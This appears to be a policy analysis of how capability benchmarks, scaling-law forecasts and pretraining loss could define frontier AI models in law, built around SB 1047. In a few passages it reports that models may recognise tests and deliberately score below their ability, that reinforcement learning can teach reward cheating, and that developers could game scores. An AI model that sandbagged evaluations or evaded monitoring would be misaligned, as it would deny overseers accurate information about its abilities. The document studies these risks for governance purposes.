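The usual defence is to keep the questions secret, as Epoch AI does with part of FrontierMath, and the United States has turned to classified benchmarks. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise calls for auditors' criteria to be protected against gaming. But if a legal definition relies on a secret test, a company can't check for itself whether the law covers its model. A reasonable compromise would be to publish sample questions and the scoring method, and have an independent body run the real test.

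### Test conditions

Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model in July 2025, one trained to answer directly and the other to reason at length first. Both versions have the same number of parameters, but Epoch AI scores the direct version at 139.0 and the reasoning version at 144.8. The best model of 2024, o1, scores 142.7, so only the reasoning version scores higher.

Elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do, includes giving the model extra training or extra running time. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of several models that use more computation on each answer. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, a difference equal to about two and a half months of progress. Tools also affect what a model can do, as does the surrounding software that lets it run code and check its own work.

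Testers don't always use the same settings for every model, even within one table. In Epoch AI's scores for models up to December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could use up to 32,000 tokens for reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 could use 59,000. GPT-5.2 ran at "xhigh" and GPT-5 at "high". This is a sensible way to estimate roughly what each product can do, but a company just above the threshold would have plenty of grounds to dispute its score.

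A law could specify the best benchmark result that anyone can obtain, the result with the developer's default settings, or the result with a fixed budget per task. The best obtainable result reflects the danger most closely, because a determined criminal will also try to get the most out of a model. It also changes the most after a model's release, because people keep finding better ways to use the model. A fixed budget is easier to enforce, and a regulator could raise it as running a model gets cheaper.

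### Models that recognise tests, and developers who aim for a score

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This is fairly harmless on an ordinary benchmark, such as a mathematics exam, because everyone wants the model to do its best. But if a high score has consequences, such as further testing or a delayed release, a model that has learned about those consequences in training could answer below its ability when it recognises a test. A legal threshold would add another such consequence.

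At present, developers mostly want high scores. Epoch AI warns that companies can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, so that the index overrates them, and it sees some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively. Companies may also publish only their flattering results, so Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards.

If a high score brought legal duties, some developers would want a lower one. Heim and Koessler object that a developer can hold a score down without making the model much less useful, and the index makes this more worrying by showing how small a reduction would be enough. For example, to bring its capability down from 145 to a line set at o1's 142.7, a model would have to score 45% on WeirdML instead of 49%, and 36% on ARC-AGI instead of 48%. A regulator might notice if the model did much worse on a few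 tests than its other results predicted, but modestly lower scores on every test would look like those of a slightly weaker model.

A developer could also avoid being scored. The index requires results on at least four benchmarks, so a company that published fewer and gave testers no access would have no score. Such gaps are tolerable in a voluntary index, but a regulator would need the legal power to demand access to the model and would probably need to choose the testers.

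### The best model of 2024 as a legal line

Suppose a legislature had adopted the index and covered every model at least as capable as the best one released in 2024. In the scores Epoch AI published from data of 1 September 2026, that model is o1, with a score of 142.67 and a 90% interval of 140.92 to 143.72.

OpenAI released o1 on 17 December. The next-best model of the year was the smaller o1-mini, which scored 136.6. If OpenAI had waited until January to release o1, the standard would have been 6 points lower, a difference of about five months of progress.

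A strict way to apply the line is to compare intervals. A later model is clearly above o1 if its whole interval is higher than o1's, and clearly below if its whole interval is lower. If the two overlap, the case is undecided. The index has scores for 60 models released in 2025, counting updated versions separately:

| Result | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly above o1 | 16 | o3, Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
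| Undecided | 26 | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Clearly below o1 | 18 | Grok 3, GPT-4.5, the original DeepSeek-R1 |

Some of these results are close. R1 counts as clearly below o1 because its interval ends 0.11 points below o1's. Kimi K2 Thinking is undecided because its interval overlaps by 0.09 points, although its central score is more than 3 points higher.

This test is stricter than it looks. If two models have independent errors of similar size, and their 90% intervals just fail to overlap, the chance that the ranking is wrong is only about 1%. If a legislature accepted "more likely than not" instead, it would compare the central scores, and the law would cover 28 of the 60 models rather than 16. If developers had to prove that their models were weaker than o1, it would cover 42. The measurements are the same in all three cases, so the number of covered models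 depends heavily on the standard of proof and who has to meet it.

Epoch AI has since adopted a new statistical method that can compare two models directly, instead of checking whether their separate intervals overlap (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). This should settle some of the undecided cases, but not those where the models really are about equal.

A fixed line becomes easier to apply as the frontier moves away from it. Of the 58 models in the table released between January and mid-August 2026, 46 are clearly above o1, 12 are undecided and none is clearly below. Most of the undecided models are small or cheap, such as Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A moving line would create new doubtful cases every year, including products close to the leaders.

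New data can also change the score of a model that nobody has retested, because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together. On the scores used earlier for the twelve-month rule, Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.02 points ahead of o1. In the September 2026 table it is 0.35 points behind, so it would have lost its status as a frontier model even though the model itself had not changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved in the other direction, from 1.8 points below o1 to 0.3 above. Such revisions are good statistical practice, but a law that used the index would have to name a particular version or fix each model's status on a particular date.

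### Error at the top of the scale

METR uses a more concrete measure, the length of the software tasks that a model can complete. It pays human programmers to do the same tasks and records how long they take. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. Timothy Lee lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

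METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66. The upper end is 13 times the lower, which is nearly four doublings. Time horizons had been doubling every six or seven months, so the interval covers about two years of progress. METR's staff have asked people not to treat the figure as precise. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change an estimate of around 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

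The cause is a shortage of hard tasks. The longest in the collection take people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so the tasks gave little evidence of where its ability stopped. Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so a single trial of a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Few experienced programmers can also set aside a month for it.

The wide interval would matter for some legal thresholds but not others. Opus 4.6 would exceed a threshold set at o1's 40 minutes several times over, even at the bottom of its interval. But if the threshold were 40 hours, nobody could tell whether the model exceeded it.

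The general index has much narrower intervals because it pools many tests. For Opus 4.6 the interval is 153.3 to 156.6, a width equal to about three months of progress. But the interval only covers errors that the statistical model accounts for. The model assumes that one number can describe an AI system's ability and that each benchmark follows the S-shaped curve, and it can't correct for contamination or weak elicitation that affects most of the tests.

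Anthropic has its own version of the index, which adds its internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's method. It includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. Few models and tests appear in both the internal and the public data, so scores on the two scales are not comparable. Anthropic publishes the results only as a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values extracted from it.

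Most of the hundreds of benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. To see whether progress had sped up, Anthropic compared the index's trend before and after an earlier model. The later trend was 1.86 times as steep with one choice of earlier model and 4.28 times as steep with another. Both figures suggest that progress accelerated, but a law that depended on the size of the acceleration would need to specify in advance how to calculate it.

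### When developers cannot rule a threshold out

AI companies have run into the same shortage of hard tests when applying the capability thresholds in their own safety policies. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Transformer's *Going in blind* found the phrase "we cannot rule out" throughout the companies' safety reports.

Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, so the company could no longer use them to track progress. Its tests of AI research automation could rule out the next level of risk, the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, only for models below certain scores, and Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those scores. Anthropic therefore surveyed 16 employees, who thought the model probably wasn't capable enough, and the company acknowledged that some uncertainty remained. It also said that ruling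 out its next threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was less clear-cut than it would have liked.

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the company's "High" threshold for cybersecurity risk, but treated the model as if it had because the company couldn't rule it out.

These decisions were voluntary, and OpenAI's was the cautious one. Under a statute that covered models which "have reached" a certain ability, a less careful company could have concluded from the same evidence that it had no duties. If the statute instead covered any model for which the developer couldn't rule the ability out, developers would have a reason to pay for better tests. But a test that every leading model passes can't rule the ability out for any of them, so the law would gradually cover them all, including some that are harmless.

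### General performance and dangerous ability

In those cases Anthropic and OpenAI were testing for particular dangers, whereas SB 1047's clause referred to general performance. The two are fairly closely related in general-purpose models, because a model that is better at reasoning and programming is usually better at hacking too, but they don't match exactly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the best open models are about 4 months behind the best closed ones in general ability and 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity. The estimates date from May and October 2026, so timing may explain part of the difference.

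A model that trails the leading models can still be dangerous. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity scale, matching the level closed models had reached six months earlier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in a controlled test it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from security patches that had not yet reached users. The danger depends on how quickly people update their browsers, not on the model's rank among its competitors.

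General tests are least useful for specialised models. A model trained to design proteins can't solve mathematics problems or fix software bugs, so it would get a very low score on the general index or, more likely, none. Biden's executive order set a separate, lower compute threshold for such models. Epoch AI similarly has a separate scale for cybersecurity, which includes many benchmarks that the general index leaves out. A model can have a cybersecurity score without having a general one.

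A threshold based on general performance could also cover a model that has become no better at helping someone make a weapon. A company could raise a model's general score by improving its mathematics and knowledge of law while filtering biology out of the training data. Covering such a model is tolerable if the threshold only selects models for closer testing, but if it were the sole trigger for heavy duties, it would penalise the developer for taking the precaution that regulators most want.

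## Predicting performance before a model is trained

Because some of SB 1047's duties began before training, a developer would have had to forecast performance from the planned network size, amount of data and computing budget. Researchers usually use these to predict the model's pretraining loss, then use the loss to predict its benchmark scores. They can also predict scores directly from compute, which is closer to what the May wording of the expectation clause required.

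### From the plan to the loss

To measure a model's loss, a tester runs the model on text it hasn't seen, takes the negative logarithm of the probability it gave each actual next token, and averages the results. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 therefore means a perplexity of about 2, so the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

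A scaling law predicts this number from the plan. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which can be written as:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from the network's limited size and the limited training data. Researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, α and β by training many small models.

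If a developer divides its computing budget optimally between N and D, the loss above E falls as a power of compute, with the exponent αβ / (α + β). If α and β were both 0.3, that exponent would be 0.15. Ten times the compute would cut that loss by 29%, and a hundred times would cut it by half.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, are tried at each model size. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it at 268 million. They couldn't find a usable law with only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, but they found an accurate one with 256. The smallest models train in under an hour on one chip, so a start-up could afford much of this work. Extrapolating far beyond the experiments is riskier, because small errors in the law's constants compound.

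Large developers are confident that they can predict a model's loss. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes an OpenAI employee who said that a defining feature of the GPT models was that the company could predict their loss. The same employee said that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways", which does little to help a developer forecast a model's score.

### From the loss to the scores

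Benchmark scores don't always improve smoothly as the loss falls. On some tasks, models do no better than chance until the loss is low enough, and then improve suddenly. On a few tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in an earlier study of loss and performance. Performance improved smoothly enough to extrapolate on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, it was noisy, showed no trend, changed direction, got worse or jumped. Results also depended on the experimental set-up. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one research group's results but followed a clean trend in another's. Measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which training data set looked better for one task.

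These results came from small models, and better methods might make some of the irregular tasks predictable. Still, the results are a good reason for a developer not to base a legal decision on one benchmark, or on a trend that someone else measured with different data.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They trained 130 models at Apple, the largest with 17 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They left out the loss and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

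−ln(Q) = a / C^b

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, C is training compute, and a and b are constants for each benchmark. If a model scores 50% at 10^21 operations and b is 0.2, the formula predicts 65% at 10^22 and 76% at 10^23.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. Predicting the loss first, and then performance from the loss, produced errors about three times as large because mistakes in the first step carried over into the second.

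The forecasts were accurate under specific conditions. Every model used the same design and data mix, and the main forecasts also kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. Forecasts were reliable only above a minimum amount of compute that varied by task. When the researchers trained on web text alone, the models' scores in code and mathematics fell to about the level of guessing. They tested only base models, before any later training, and their largest run used about 2,500 times less compute than 10^26 operations.

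A developer that has already trained a series of smaller models with the same recipe can therefore forecast the next base model's scores quite well if the new run is less than ten times larger. A developer trying a new design, or one without a series of its own, can't claim the same accuracy.

Such a company could instead look at what others have achieved. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for about 7,000 models, nearly all of them finished models that had been trained further after pretraining. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. At 10^24 operations, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

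The researchers then checked whether a boundary fitted to one period held in the next. It did on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the boundary kept rising. The estimate of what a model with 13 billion parameters could score on the hard problems went from 3% at the beginning of the data to 94% at the end, so a developer who relied on the early figure would have had an estimate that was far too low within a few years. The four stable results offer limited reassurance, because the researchers checked the boundaries on three later periods of only about three months each.

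Zhang and colleagues also found that three underlying factors explained most of the variation across the six benchmarks, and that only the largest factor rose clearly with compute. This supports Scott Wiener's argument to the Senate Judiciary Committee that average performance is more predictable than performance on any one task. SB 1047's reference to "general performance" was sensible for the same reason.

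The top-2% boundary would suit a broad reading of "could reasonably be expected", since it shows what a developer could achieve, though most achieve less. A law that used it would cover many models that turned out weaker than the standard. Using the typical result instead would miss the best models. Whose forecast should count is a legal question, but the choice can change the predicted score by more than any of the statistical errors.

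### What the plan leaves out

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when pretraining was the main source of progress, officials could roughly predict how large an advance a new model would be from the resources that went into it. Reinforcement learning has made this much harder. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, the techniques behind reasoning models gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training matched the performance of one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training.

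GPT-4o, from May 2024, scores 128.8 on Epoch AI's index, and o1, from that December, scores about 142.7. Figures published later show that their base models were about equally good. A forecaster who knew the quality of o1's base model and assumed the usual later training would have predicted a score about 14 points too low, a difference equal to a year's progress at the recent rate. OpenAI presumably expected a large gain because it had developed o1's training method, but an outside expert had little basis for predicting one.

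Forecasts can also be too high. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, published in December 2024, describes press reports that large training runs had disappointed the leading companies. OpenAI's Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, was better than earlier models, but the improvement was reportedly much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Google's next Gemini model also reportedly fell short of the company's expectations. The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed such accounts of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus, writing that the model had performed well and that Anthropic had kept it back to help train a smaller one.

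Extra running time is easier to allow for, provided the forecaster specifies how much. Krajewski and colleagues also modelled what happens when a model gets several attempts at a programming problem, and predicted the success rate of larger runs to within about 3 percentage points on average. But they knew the number of attempts, whereas a developer can't know before training what tools its customers will connect to the model or how long they will let it run.

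### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after it released Claude Opus 4.6. On the company's internal version of the capabilities index (AECI), its best models up to Opus 4.6 had improved by about 13.6 points a year, or about 2 points every two months. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line, a level the trend would have reached about five months later.

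Outsiders could hardly have predicted this. They had to extrapolate by fitting a line or curve to the scores of released models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published the same month, tested several kinds of curve on data not used to fit them. It found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A forecaster could therefore have justified a steeper line than the long-run average, but no public curve showed that the next model would be so far above the trend.

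Anthropic had much better information. It knew it was training a larger class of model than Opus. When pretraining ended, it could also measure the loss, which Kaplan says can forecast how strong a model will be. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the figures that Kaplan published in December, gives Mythos Preview a loss of 0.250. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet in 2024 and early 2025 all had a loss of 0.279. So Anthropic had a strong sign that the model would be unusually good before it began the later training. The public got the same number eight months later. Anthropic may still not have known how many points the model would gain.

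The next model in the older class, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. The trend predicted the performance of another Opus model well but predicted that of a bigger model poorly.

Forecasters then had to decide whether Mythos Preview was a single jump or the start of faster progress. Using METR's chart of Anthropic's models, the forum user dprkay (2026) argued in *dprkay's Shortform* that it was both, with a jump followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before. METR's own line rose by 29 points a year. A one-year forecast using METR's line would therefore differ by about 15 points from one using the old line.

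Extrapolating a short trend can produce a very large forecast. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the jump, starts from a time horizon of 87 hours, assumes that it doubles every month, and arrives at 11,136 hours by the end of 2026, more than five years of full-time work. It adds that nobody should expect the doubling time to stay constant. The starting point was also uncertain, since METR's estimate for the weaker Opus 4.6 had already been very imprecise.

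This uncertainty would have mattered little under SB 1047's clause, because by 2026 a leading developer's next model was certain to beat the 2024 standard, whether or not it was 6 points above the trend. The same error would matter a great deal if a duty started just above the level of the best existing models, because Mythos Preview could have passed that level months before anyone outside the company expected.

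### Loss as a shared limit

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss to limit the pace of AI development. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI paper, reported the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on its own computer code, which the models had not seen in training. Pachocki suggested common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He proposed a voluntary industry standard, but a legislature could use the same measure to define a frontier model.

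Pachocki mainly argues that a single number, loss, has tracked a wide range of abilities. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in writing. Below 0.8, models became very strong at cybersecurity and mathematics. Benchmarks from the time of GPT-3 are useless for today's models, but loss still separates them. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which would give them time to prepare.

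However, the company could not have said in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki stresses this, and expects more "transformative capabilities" between losses of 0.70 and 0.68 without knowing what they will be. A low loss is therefore a reason to test a model thoroughly, but testers can't work out from it which abilities to look for.

When models will reach that range is also uncertain. Cotra and Denain's analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's best internal model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November. From there, the company would reach 0.70 in two and a half months at the new rate, or in about 17 months at the old rate.

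The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the change happened because OpenAI struggled to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Pachocki similarly attributes the drop mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to AI's help. If they are right, the fast rate may not last. Someone who knew the recipe could have used a scaling law to predict the loss of each new run reasonably well, but outsiders who extended the historical trend could not have predicted the change.

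#### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit.

Its clearest limitation is that it ignores reinforcement learning. The table combines the losses with AECI scores, as 机器之心 reports them. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives matching figures, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) repeats the scores for GPT-4o and o3. The two companies measured loss on different data, so losses are comparable only within a company.

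| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher.

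Kaplan also thinks that loss is too easy to manipulate. A developer could make it look worse by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training, or by training partly on a different objective, without weakening the finished product. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. He argues that a company could lower its score on a general index only by making its product worse or lying. Heim and Koessler think benchmark scores are easier to manipulate than that, and they have a point when the reduction is small. Kaplan's argument works best if an independent tester runs the same product that customers get.

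His last objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, misaligned behaviour was rarer in the models with stronger pretraining. The score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

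He would keep loss as an early warning and add measures taken after training: general benchmarks, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would work within the companies, and developers would wait for a period before using each new model for research.

#### How good is the case for loss?

Pachocki had already conceded several of these points. His post lists four problems: companies use different data, loss doesn't correspond to any useful task, it leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. As models approach that limit, a small fall in loss may bring a large gain in ability.

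The difficulty of comparing companies may be the easiest to reduce. Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data and got a loss of 0.819, similar to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two losses were directly comparable because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Other companies divide it differently, so they would need a measure such as loss per byte of text. Even then, the comparison would be limited because companies never train on the same data, and Lourie and colleagues (2026) state that equal loss is good evidence of equal ability only when the training data are the same.

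A defender of loss could also point out that GPT-4.5 hadn't received o3's reinforcement learning, so its score probably understated what OpenAI could have built on the same base. A measure of potential is useful if a limit is meant to apply before the stronger model is built. But a rule about potential still has to account for the products companies make, and by Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's chart, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

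A given fall in loss also does not raise capability scores by a fixed number of points. OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster in 2026, but general capability indexes did not speed up to match. METR's researchers hypothesize that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

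Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit on loss despite sharing many of the objections. To show how loss could be manipulated, they describe a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, whose loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to something that occurs in the test. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have to read the training code to catch subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep finding better methods while the limit was in force, and could advance very quickly once it ended. They still think a limit would gain time, and that the industry could improve an imperfect standard later.

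For a legal definition, loss is most useful for correcting a performance forecast made before training. A developer would measure the loss when pretraining ends and correct the forecast before starting reinforcement learning. Loss can't replace a test of the finished model, because a law that relied on loss alone would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as the same.

### How wide a margin?

How wide the margin should be depends mainly on whether the training method is new. For a developer that knows its own recipe, plans a moderately larger run and intends to use familiar later training, extrapolating the base model's scores adds an error of a few percentage points per benchmark, or at most 3 index points on the two example benchmarks described earlier. The later training is harder to predict, and even a well-established trend was off by 6 points for Mythos Preview. A margin of 6 points either way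 therefore seems reasonable, though this is a judgement based on a few cases.

New methods mostly make forecasts too low. The change from GPT-4o to o1 added about 15 points, so a forecast range that allows for a similar surprise should run from 6 points below the central estimate to 15 points above it.

Suppose the legal line is set at about 143, which was o1's score and the best of 2024. With the narrower margin, a developer whose central forecast is between 137 and 149 can't tell which side of the line its model will fall on. Scores rise about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a training run at the top of that range uses about 20 times as much compute as one at the bottom. With the wider margin, the range starts at 128, and the ratio is more than 200.

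Outside that range, the forecast settles whether a company is covered. A company that expects its model to score 170 is covered even if its forecast is badly wrong, and one that expects 110 is not. Developers of mid-sized models are left uncertain, including many of the smaller companies that SB 1047's critics were worried about. They also have the fewest earlier training runs to base a forecast on.

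## What "reasonably" would require in law

If a forecast couldn't show whether a model would meet the 2024 standard, the outcome under SB 1047's expectation clause would have depended on the word "reasonably", which the drafters didn't define. Courts usually treat the word as an objective standard, which here would mean what a competent developer would have expected with the information available at the time.

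Under an objective standard, a company's sincere belief that its model would be weak is not enough alone to exempt the model. If its engineers expected a weak model because they had ignored the results of their smaller training runs, a court could still find that the law covered it. If they had made no forecast, the court would ask what a competent forecast would have shown. A company that forecast carefully but got it wrong would have a good defence.

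California courts routinely apply standards like this. Under section 1714 of the Civil Code, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill", and juries decide what ordinary care is, often with help from expert witnesses. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) acknowledges that reasonableness is common in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, but cautions that the word appears in so many of the bill's definitions and duties that the bill as a whole might be hard to interpret.

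Tort law is only partly comparable. Drivers know before they start the car that they owe a duty of care, and reasonableness determines only whether they met it. In the expectation clause, reasonableness determined whether a company had any duties.

### Whose knowledge, and when

Much of the best evidence about a coming model is private. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview's pretraining loss about eight months before the public did. Tort law partly settles whether such evidence counts, because courts expect people with special knowledge to use it. A developer could not ignore its own unpublished results or a better training method that only it had. A rival's secret results should not count against the developer, since even a highly competent developer would not have discovered them.

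The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, handled a similar question less fairly in its rule for judging whether a developer had been reasonable in claiming an exemption. A risk, or a weakness in the developer's testing, counted as "reasonably foreseeable" if another developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time of release. A finding by certain official or testing bodies also counted. The rule did not require the other developer to have published anything, so a company could have been at fault for missing something that only its competitor knew.

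The expectation clause had no such rule, and it didn't specify the date on which the expectation should be judged. Suppose the legal threshold is 143 on Epoch AI's index. In January a company forecasts a score of 135 and starts training without the bill's precautions. In May pretraining ends with an unusually low loss, and the company raises its forecast to 146. In August the finished model scores 148. The law covers the model under the May forecast but not under the January one. A judge who hears the case two years later will know the model scored 148, and may find it hard to believe that 135 was ever a sensible forecast.

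The fairest approach is to judge each duty by the forecast available when it falls due. The January forecast would determine whether the company had to protect the model's weights from the start of training, and the May forecast would determine what it had to do from then on. The company would need dated records of both forecasts.

### A federal law that depends on foresight

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act shows how a legislature can make a foresight test workable. It requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. An employer may give less notice if the closing or layoff was caused by business circumstances that were not reasonably foreseeable "as of the time that notice would have been required". The quoted words set the date at which foreseeability is judged, which protects employers from being judged in hindsight.

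The Labor Department's regulations include further details that SB 1047 lacked. They compare the employer with a similar one using commercially reasonable judgement, and they require the employer to prove that the exception applies. An employer that qualifies must still give as much notice as it can and explain the delay.

Courts have also had to decide how likely an event must be before it is foreseeable. In *Halkias v. General Dynamics* (1998), workers lost their jobs after the Navy cancelled a contract for attack aircraft. The programme had been in trouble for some time, so cancellation was clearly possible. The federal appeals court held that cancellation had to be probable to count as foreseeable, and the company won.

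The expectation clause left the same choice open. If a court had followed *Halkias*, the law would not have covered a model with a 40% chance of matching the 2024 standard.

However, employers can tell whether the employment law applies to them by counting their workers, and the law uses foresight only to excuse them. SB 1047 used foresight to decide whom the law covered, which leaves a company with much less to rely on when working out whether it is covered.

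### Who has to prove it

In an ordinary civil case in California, the side making a claim must prove the facts behind it, usually by showing that they are more likely true than not. The state's Attorney General, who would have enforced SB 1047, would therefore have had to prove that a model was covered. Most of the evidence would have been in the developer's files.

This level of proof is separate from the probability in the forecast. The Attorney General might prove beyond any doubt that the company's engineers put the chance of a match at 40%, and still lose if the clause required a match to be probable.

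A legislature could instead make the developer prove that its model was not covered. The developer is better placed to provide the evidence, because it has the training plans and the results of earlier runs. This would also make the law cover more models, 42 rather than 28 in the earlier example with the threshold at o1's score. A compromise would shift the burden of proof only above a published amount of compute, so that a start-up with a small training run would not have to prove that its model was not covered.

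### The fair-notice objection

A company should be able to find out whether a law applies to it before it acts. This is partly a constitutional principle in the United States, where courts can strike down a law so vague that ordinary people must guess at its meaning.

A constitutional challenge to the expectation clause would probably have failed. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that economic regulation faces a less strict vagueness test, partly because businesses can be expected to study the law in advance and may be able to ask officials what it means. It also held that someone whose conduct a law clearly covers can't complain that the law is vague for others, so a company planning a model far above the 2024 standard would have had no case.

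The objection is much stronger as an argument about policy. A company with a central forecast of 143 couldn't have learned its status by reading the bill more carefully or hiring a better lawyer. The usual reply, that a company in doubt can comply, is fair when compliance means sending a notice, but SB 1047 also required the ability to shut the model down, a detailed testing protocol and an annual certification under penalty of perjury. The penalty for a first violation could have reached $5 million for a model that cost $50 million to develop.

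Courts can make a vague standard clearer, as they did with the employment law, but only one lawsuit at a time. The *Halkias* ruling came seven years after the layoffs. If a court took that long to explain what developers should have expected of a 2025 model, few people would still be using the model by then.

### The limited duty exemption

SB 1047 required a second forecast from developers that wanted a "limited duty exemption" from most of the bill's duties. They had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that their covered model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. Hazardous capabilities included helping to create weapons that cause mass casualties and enabling cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million in damage.

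A developer could claim the exemption before training by comparing its planned model with one that already had an exemption, or with one that the bill didn't cover and that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. The planned model had to be no more capable in general than the comparison model and perform worse on *all* the relevant benchmarks. The developer then had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury.

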